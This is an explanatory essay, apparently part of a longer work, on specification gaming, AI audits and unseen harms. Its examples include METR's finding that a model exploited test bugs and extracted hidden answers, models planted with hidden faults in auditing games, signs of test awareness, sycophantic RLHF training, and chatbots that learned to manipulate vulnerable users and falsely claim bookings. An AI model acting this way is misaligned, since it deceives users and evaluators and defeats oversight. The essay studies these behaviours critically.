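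Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and no interpretability tool helped. It succeeded by getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent posed as employees of different AI companies and compared the replies. It identified the fault in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This method could reveal the kind of user missing from the test set because planting the behaviour had left traces of those users in the model. A fault that nobody planted might not leave such traces.

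Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise across the whole of a model's training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a separate set of models with planted biases, the success of black-box audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. That is encouraging for audits of chatbots, but a system that only ranks résumés produces no text in which to express a bias.

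### Whether the readings are true

Turning a model's activations into English makes them readable, but the English may be wrong. Anthropic warns that its tool for doing this sometimes invents details about the text a model has just processed. An auditor can check those details against the original text. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

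Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the difficulty lies in the training objective. A description succeeds if the other network can reconstruct the activation from it, so the description has to identify the activation but need not say correctly what the activation does. Reconstruction is therefore only a proxy for truth, and a good score doesn't show that the explanation is true.

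Some researchers prefer to test an explanation of a model's behavior by changing the model directly. In one experiment, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the change would probably not have had that effect. But each prompt takes a great deal of work to analyze this way, and a commercial model answers an enormous number of them.

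Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to check some of their readings. In one, they replaced the rabbit in a description with a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model. The model then changed its planned rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but doubt that they can also establish that an activation is a belief rather than, say, a representation of the instructions.

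The dispute affects how to interpret one of Anthropic's findings. Its tool picked up signs that a model was treating its situation as a test on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld point out that the underlying activation might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. Either reading is a concern for testers, because a model whose computations distinguish tests from ordinary use might behave differently in the two, just as a car's behaviour might depend on the angle of its steering wheel.

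An affected person usually needs to know whether changing some detail of the input would have changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a simple version of this question in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave a small language model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model chose wrongly, an AI judge used a tool's reading of the model's activations to decide whether the square had influenced the choice. The judge's accuracy improved early in the tool's training and then levelled off, and improvements to the tool that helped with other tasks did not help with this one. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several such techniques were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a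 model's behaviour.

The researchers removed the misleading square and asked the question again to find out the right answer. For counterfactuals like this, black-box testing takes less effort than reading activations and is more reliable, as long as the tester can run the system and knows which detail to change.

The computation required also limits inspection. Anthropic's tool generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to explain each activation, so running it on all of a long transcript is impractical. Inspection may come to need less computation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.7 million such explanations in audits for concealment and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. On three of the four datasets, reading 5 percent of the positions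 in a conversation was almost as likely to turn up an explanation about the threat as reading all of them. The audits searched for known threats, however, and the amount of computation saved varied with the task.

### When nobody knows there is something to find

In all the auditing games, the auditors knew that the model had a fault, so they could keep looking until they found it, and someone could then tell them whether they were right. An auditor of a newly deployed system doesn't know whether there is a fault to find, and no one can confirm the findings. Bricken and colleagues ask how an auditor could know that an audit had caught everything. Researchers can use planted faults to answer that question only for similar faults.

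A clean audit may be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and that an audit raises no false alarms and finds the fault 58 percent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did. The audit catches 29 of the faulty models and passes the other 21 along with the 50 sound ones, so about 30 percent of the models that pass are faulty. With a success rate of 15 percent, the share is about 46 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent expected without an audit. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes the tool reveals a model's true thoughts will treat its failure to find anything as proof that nothing is wrong.

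Real audits also raise false alarms. The agent in AuditBench had to make ten guesses about every model, so it would have made ten even about a model with nothing wrong. False alarms are a bigger problem when the fault is rare. A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, reports a noise floor of 4 percent when Anthropic's tool looked for signs of test awareness in ordinary use. If a detector for gaming had the same false-alarm rate and gaming occurred in 1 of 10,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 400 false alarms for each real case, or about 100 if the rate were 1 percent. A reviewer who expects to find nothing might well give up before reaching the real case.

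Interpretability has nevertheless helped with faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model's activations seemed to represent the user as a native speaker of that language, which led them to training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. The behaviour was obvious in this case, and the tool helped to find its cause. A better example for specification gaming comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where, according to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. But the researchers worked for the developer, had access to the model's activations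 and were already looking for signs of trouble.

### Gaming that the experts noticed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found a lot of specification gaming when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

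METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

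| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of its rivals, but it based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

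METR had an unusually good chance of noticing cheating. The tasks had explicit rules, METR was looking for violations, and OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw written reasoning. Even so, METR could mark down only the cheating it detected. Any it missed would have counted as honest success and raised the lowest estimate.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment, and a conventional evaluation before release doesn't provide that access. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions,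 but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR could call the behaviour cheating because each task stated what counted as a solution. A hiring score or a recommended video comes with no such statement, and the person who receives it sees only that one output, with nothing to compare it to.

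## Harm that the affected person cannot see

People complain about a product only after they notice that it has let them down. An unseen harm is a loss that the affected person does not recognise as a loss, or does not connect with the system that caused it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper in the sociology of law, studies such losses and divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. A person names an injury by recognising that an experience was harmful, blames someone by holding them at fault, and claims by asking them for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side refuses all or part of the claim.

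One of their examples is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years expected to have trouble breathing. They claimed compensation only after they came to see their breathlessness as a problem and held an employer or an asbestos manufacturer responsible. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most injuries drop out at these early steps, before they reach a court or complaints office. These injuries are also hard to count, because asking workers about their symptoms may be what makes them notice. Later research suggests that the path from injury to claim is less orderly. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviews 572 articles that use the scheme and finds that institutions, politics, culture and the people around an injured person all affect whether a problem becomes a legal case.

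The scheme begins with an experience that someone dislikes, but some losses involve no such experience. In *Faceless harms* (2026), Wood uses the title phrase for injuries to a person's lifetime wellbeing that the person never consciously experiences, because they close off opportunities nobody knew existed. His examples include damage to a reputation after someone publishes private details online, and algorithms that sort people and hand out opportunities accordingly.

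Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, as is common with medical treatment and legal advice. The seller can provide too little or too much, or charge for more than was done. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard model of such a market with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer. The small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the big one costs 6 and solves both. If nothing keeps sellers honest, theory predicts that they will always provide the small treatment and charge for the big one. Big problems then go unsolved, and because buyers expect this, the price falls to 3. Total income is then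 12, compared with 24 if buyers can check which treatment they received or sellers are liable for solving the problem.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. When Erlei and Meub had AI agents play buyers and sellers for 16 rounds, the buyers learned to enter the market when prices were low, but the sellers kept cheating unless the researchers had told them to care about others. Reputation had only small and inconsistent effects, though it has helped more reliably in experiments with people.

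An employer that buys a hiring tool is in a similar position, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. The applicants are even worse off, since they did not choose the tool and cannot switch to another one.

### What a person may not know

People who do not know about a bad outcome cannot name an injury. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it. Other people know the outcome but have nobody to blame, because they do not know that it was wrongful or what caused it. A rejected applicant may assume that better candidates applied. An applicant turned down for lacking a qualification she holds can see the mistake, but cannot tell whether a recruiter or a program made it.

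People who know they have been harmed may still not make a claim. In 2013, Michigan began using an automated system called MiDAS to review unemployment benefits. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that MiDAS flagged twice as many applications as fraudulent as the earlier manual process had, and that an estimated 85 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. People could see that their wages had been docked and their tax refunds seized, but they sought redress less often than expected because the appeals procedure was confusing.

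### Why some losses are invisible

People most often miss the harm because they cannot see how a better system would have treated them. A borrower offered a loan at 9 percent cannot tell that a sounder lending model would have set the rate at 7 percent. She sees only one offer, and it may look reasonable.

Some harm shows up only when someone compares how often it occurs in different groups. Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 people would ordinarily develop a certain cancer, but 40 in every 1,000 do so downwind of a nuclear test site. The radiation has caused about a quarter of the cases there, but no patient can tell from her own illness whether hers is one of them.

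People find it even harder to notice an opportunity they were never offered. An unsuccessful job applicant at least receives a refusal, but if a platform never shows a woman the job advert, she has no date, letter or decision to question.

Finally, a loss may be too slow or too thinly spread for anyone to notice. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, points out that one piece of personal data may reveal little about someone while a hundred may reveal a lot, and that a single attempt at manipulation may be innocuous while a hundred can shape a person's decisions. Losses accumulate in the same way when pricing software adds a few pence to each purchase. Lu also holds that such harms have contributed to mental illness among teenagers and to the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021. These claims are much harder to establish, because both had many other possible causes and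 researchers find small losses as hard to trace as victims do.

### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs

The best-documented case of unseen harm is an American hospital algorithm that used patients' costs to estimate their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it from the inside, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial product.

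Many American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help with coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide who will benefit most, assuming that these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

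At the hospital in the study, the algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on insurance claims from the previous year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year.

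This choice was understandable because sicker people generally cost more to treat, cost data are easy to obtain, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the information that went into them, the quantity that the algorithm predicted, and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Their main test was to compare Black and White patients with the same score. If *R* is the score and *H* is a measure of later ill health, an unbiased score would satisfy

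E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

which means that patients with equal scores are, on average, equally ill whatever their race. They were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses can be misleading, because someone who seldom sees a doctor has fewer chances to receive one. But test results showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

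In the same comparison, costs were almost equal. Among patients with the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm was predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs was bound to understate their needs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors.

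To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer rule. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The target made a large difference to who came out in the top 3 percent:

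| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three were reasonably good at finding expensive patients and sick ones, so a hospital could have defended any of them on its accuracy.

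The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker only after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated it on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then changed the algorithm's target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

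That figure comes from a trial on the maker's data and does not show what happened to patients' care. The researchers kept working with the maker, unpaid, to bring a better target into a later version. They hoped other companies would follow, but Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings. The study did not name the product, so a patient who read about it could not tell whether her hospital used the algorithm. The case remains a standard example in legal writing, though it is sometimes exaggerated. Lu describes the algorithm as having denied Black patients medical treatment, when it affected who was considered for extra help.

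### What the patient, the doctor and the hospital could see

A patient whom the algorithm passed over received no refusal, because she had not applied for anything. She went on seeing her usual doctor and probably did not know that the programme or the score existed. Even if she had learned that she was at the 90th percentile, she could have learned nothing from it without the scores and medical records of other people.

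Her doctor might well notice that she was sicker than her score suggested, and could recommend her for the programme if the hospital had flagged her. But a pattern across patients is hard to see from one practice. A doctor with 2,000 patients like those in the study would have about 60 above the automatic cut-off, of whom about 11 would be Black. Those 11 would average one more chronic condition than the other 49, but in groups that small the gap could easily be due to chance.

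The enrolment figures suggest that doctors corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and the researchers' test could not distinguish the two. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

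The hospital was in a much better position than either, since it held the scores, the medical records and patients' self-reported race. It could have made the same comparison as the researchers at any time. But the natural way to check a tool that predicts costs is to compare its predictions with actual costs, and the algorithm would have passed that check for both Black and White patients. To find the fault, someone at the hospital had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

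### Harm that nobody feels

Some philosophers hold that only a person's experiences affect how well their life goes. This may seem to imply that nobody can be harmed by a loss they never feel. If so, Wood's faceless harms would not be harms.

Even if only experiences can make a person's life better or worse, most people who unknowingly miss a benefit are still harmed. A patient who misses out on a care programme may later feel the effects of uncontrolled diabetes without knowing that extra help might have prevented them. Someone who never hears of a better job misses the satisfaction and security it would have brought. She is worse off because her life contains fewer good experiences than it would have with that job, even though she never experiences the loss.

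The philosophical disagreement matters more when a loss does not change someone's experiences, as when friends mock a man behind his back and he never finds out or suffers any consequence. A badly chosen proxy in hiring, lending or medicine usually changes what happens to people, so it seldom causes a loss of that kind.

Choosing what to compare their situation with is harder. The hospital meant the programme for the patients with the greatest needs, and compared with a selection that served this purpose, some patients lost a place to healthier people. The hospital could correctly say that it had merely failed to provide a benefit, and that a patient who missed the programme was no worse off than if it had never existed. But the programme did exist, and the hospital can hardly object to being judged by the programme's own purpose.

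Other cases have no such agreed standard. Felstiner and colleagues warn that researchers who count unnoticed injuries must either impose their own definition or let each person decide, and that either approach can go wrong. Few people would dispute that kidney failure is bad. It is much less clear whether an evening of watching recommended videos was a loss, and the viewer may reasonably resent being told it was.

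### Who in particular lost out

The study provides strong evidence that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients as a group, but weaker evidence that any one of them would otherwise have had a place.

The size of the gap can be worked out roughly from the study's figures. It covered about 100,000 patient-years (one patient in one calendar year), of which 11,929 belonged to Black patients. The top 3 percent is therefore about 3,000 patient-years. Raising the Black share of these from 17.7 to 46.5 percent means adding about 860. The algorithm left Black patients below the automatic cut-off in about 11,400 patient-years, so the chance that one of them would have qualified under the simulated rule is

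860 / 11,400 ≈ 7.5 percent,

or about 1 in 13. A Black patient who knew only that she had not qualified automatically would probably have missed out under the fairer rule as well.

A patient who had her file could better judge whether she had lost a place. If it showed six chronic conditions and a score just below the cut-off, she very likely had. But this would still depend on which rule replaced the old one. Someone with several well-managed conditions might qualify under an algorithm that counted conditions, but not under one that predicted emergency costs. The patient could be more confident that she had lost a fair chance of selection, which is a real loss even if she would not have been selected.

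Comparing patients by race also misses some of the people harmed. The algorithm did not use race, and its scores were too low for anyone who had received less care than they needed. A White patient who lived far from a clinic, or who could not afford to miss work, could have lost a place for the same reason. The researchers' comparison would not show this, because it groups that patient with other White patients, who did better on average.

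### When people do complain

One objection is that people do complain about AI systems, and even sue over them. Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

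His suspicion began when he received a rejection email at about half past one in the morning on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, which draws on an interview he gave to the Wall Street Journal. He wondered who could be reading applications at that hour and concluded that it was a bot. He described himself as "smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire".

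This was a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence was thin. An email sent at night shows that software sent it, but a recruiter might have made the decision that afternoon. If the employer had scheduled its rejections for office hours, he would not have had even that clue. A long run of rejections is also hard to interpret. If each application had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, which would be very suspicious. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be about 37 percent. An applicant rarely knows which figure is closer, and someone who applies for only five jobs learns almost nothing from being rejected for all of them.

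Mobley knew he had been rejected, but he could not see whether the software had scored him, what the score was based on, or how it had treated other people. Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs who later joined him, had slightly more information. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that some employers told her she did not meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. That suggests a mistake, but it does not show who or what made it.

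It was also unclear whom to blame. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions, its customers keep full control, and the technology considers only qualifications. Montgomery replies in an opinion piece that an employer's reviewers see the software's recommendation without the reasoning behind it and tend to defer to it. If that is right, the vendor can blame the employer, and the employer can blame the software. An applicant cannot tell whether the employer or the software made the decision.

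The lawsuit has survived several attempts to end it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let others continue. On 22 June 2026 she allowed most of an amended complaint to go ahead, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The complaint alleges that the software uses gaps in employment as a stand-in that counts against disabled applicants. If true, this would be specification gaming in the broad sense, since an unbroken work history is only a proxy for being able to do the job. The judge decided only that the claims could proceed, and *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, stresses that the ruling did not settle the merits.

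The case shows that a determined person can take a visible rejection to court without knowing its cause. The plaintiff sued only after more than 100 rejections and an oddly timed email, and more than three years later the court had still not decided whether the software had treated him unfairly. The patients whom the hospital's algorithm passed over had no rejection to challenge.

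## When people approve of what harms them

People who use a chatbot see its output and can rate it, unlike patients whom a hospital's algorithm passes over, so their ratings could help reveal specification gaming. But if people like answers that mislead them, their ratings hide the problem. Training also makes it more common, because developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The best-known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

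### How approval becomes the objective

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word of a very large body of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. After that comes reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Asking people about every answer would be too slow, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common version gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

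P(people prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

People are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, but if one scores a point higher, they prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Once the scores fit people's choices, the chatbot generates answers to new prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The true reward is whether an answer is correct, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward is whether people with limited time approve of it, and the training reward is an automatic prediction of their approval. The developer wants correct answers but trains for predicted approval, which is a proxy for actual approval, itself a proxy for correctness.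 Because the training reward doesn't measure correctness directly, a pleasant answer scores higher than a correct one if people prefer it. A more accurate predictor of approval would only reproduce their mistake more faithfully.

The people who judge a chatbot's responses may be paid annotators or its own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that companies are drawn to users' ratings because they are free, help make the product popular, and allow it to adapt to each person. They also warn that a model trained on these ratings can learn what pleases a particular kind of person, because users' messages reveal a lot about them. With paid annotators, a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general.

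### How much quality approval buys

Suppose that people's approval of an answer is the sum of its real quality and its flattery:

*A* = *Q* + *F*.

Suppose also that quality and flattery vary independently, each following a bell curve. If a developer selects answers whose approval is *a* points above average, their quality is above average by

*a* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*F*)).

When quality and flattery vary equally, answers chosen for approval two points above average are only one point better in quality. If flattery has three times the variance of quality, they are half a point better. The developer sees the same two-point rise in approval either way.

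This assumes that flattery neither helps nor harms the user. If each point of flattery harms the user by *c* points, perhaps by encouraging a bad decision, the user's net gain is 1 − *c* in the first case and 0.5 − 1.5*c* in the second. In the second case, the user ends up worse off once *c* exceeds one third, even though approval still rises by two points.

In real answers, agreeableness is harder to separate from quality, since a tactful answer may also be a better one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's choices favour agreement in three collections of human judgements. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and in all three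 the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so annotators' approval is a better proxy for quality than critics of training on human preferences often suppose.

In Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers, the difference was far above the averages, at 23.4 points, when the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. For the same kind of claim, it was −2.3 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Approval seems to be least reliable when people bring their own quarrels to a public site, which is fairly close to the way many people use chatbots.

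### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an approval signal went wrong in GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company says it trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

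OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

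The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had used as a reward. A hospital that compared its algorithm's cost predictions with actual costs would have made the same mistake.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look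 good.

People noticed the flattery within days because they could compare the new version of ChatGPT with the one they had used a week earlier. The change was abrupt, it reached almost everyone at once, and the flattery was extreme enough to be funny. OpenAI had also published rules discouraging sycophancy, so nobody had to argue about whether the behaviour was intended. Someone who first opened ChatGPT on 26 April had no earlier version to compare it with and might have found it friendly.

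A milder version could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Suppose each of ten updates over two years raised the share of answers that wrongly endorse the user's view by one percentage point, from 10 percent to 20 percent. A tester would have to grade almost 15,000 conversations from each version to detect the first increase with the usual statistical confidence. A developer could do this, but only if it had decided to grade for sycophancy. An ordinary user sees far too few conversations to detect the change, and approval might have risen slightly with every update.

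The fault could also have been limited to some users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault confined to 2 percent of them would have affected 10 million people and left the averages almost unchanged.

### A model that singles out vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour in users who reward it for doing so. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, where the chatbot acted as a therapist, some users gave high ratings when it encouraged them to take drugs, steal or become violent, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them to do harmful things,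 while still advising everyone else properly. In the main experiment, the background details hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held without those hints.

In another setting, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users are less likely to report this than a false booking, which they would discover at the airport.

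Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect the change. When 2 percent of the therapist's users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests, which included no such users. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in this setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's test scores, which could have reassured a developer who looked only at those.

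No real people took part, and the researchers chose which simulated users would reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what training on user feedback can do, but not how often this has happened in products. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold if even a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. That assumption seems modest, especially for the booking errors, which no user could have seen.

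### When the judges cannot check

Wen and colleagues tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

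Training made people approve of the models' work more often but barely improved its correctness:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

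In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to try.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results, which researchers often cite as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The program cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model with room for the whole text, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent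 and the gaming disappeared.

They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. The gaming also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. That is true of some work, but they had presented their set-up as standard practice, and a competent developer would try to let its model read the text it is asked about.

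The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. The original experiment and the repair suggest that honest answers can win approval when the judge can recognise them, but that otherwise approval depends on persuasion. Many people ask chatbots about things they cannot check, which makes the answers credence goods, like medical or legal advice. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for users' feedback has already caused such problems in real products.

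### What sycophantic answers do to people

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who wanted advice about a quarrel. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

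In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the work, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, in *Science* in March 2026.

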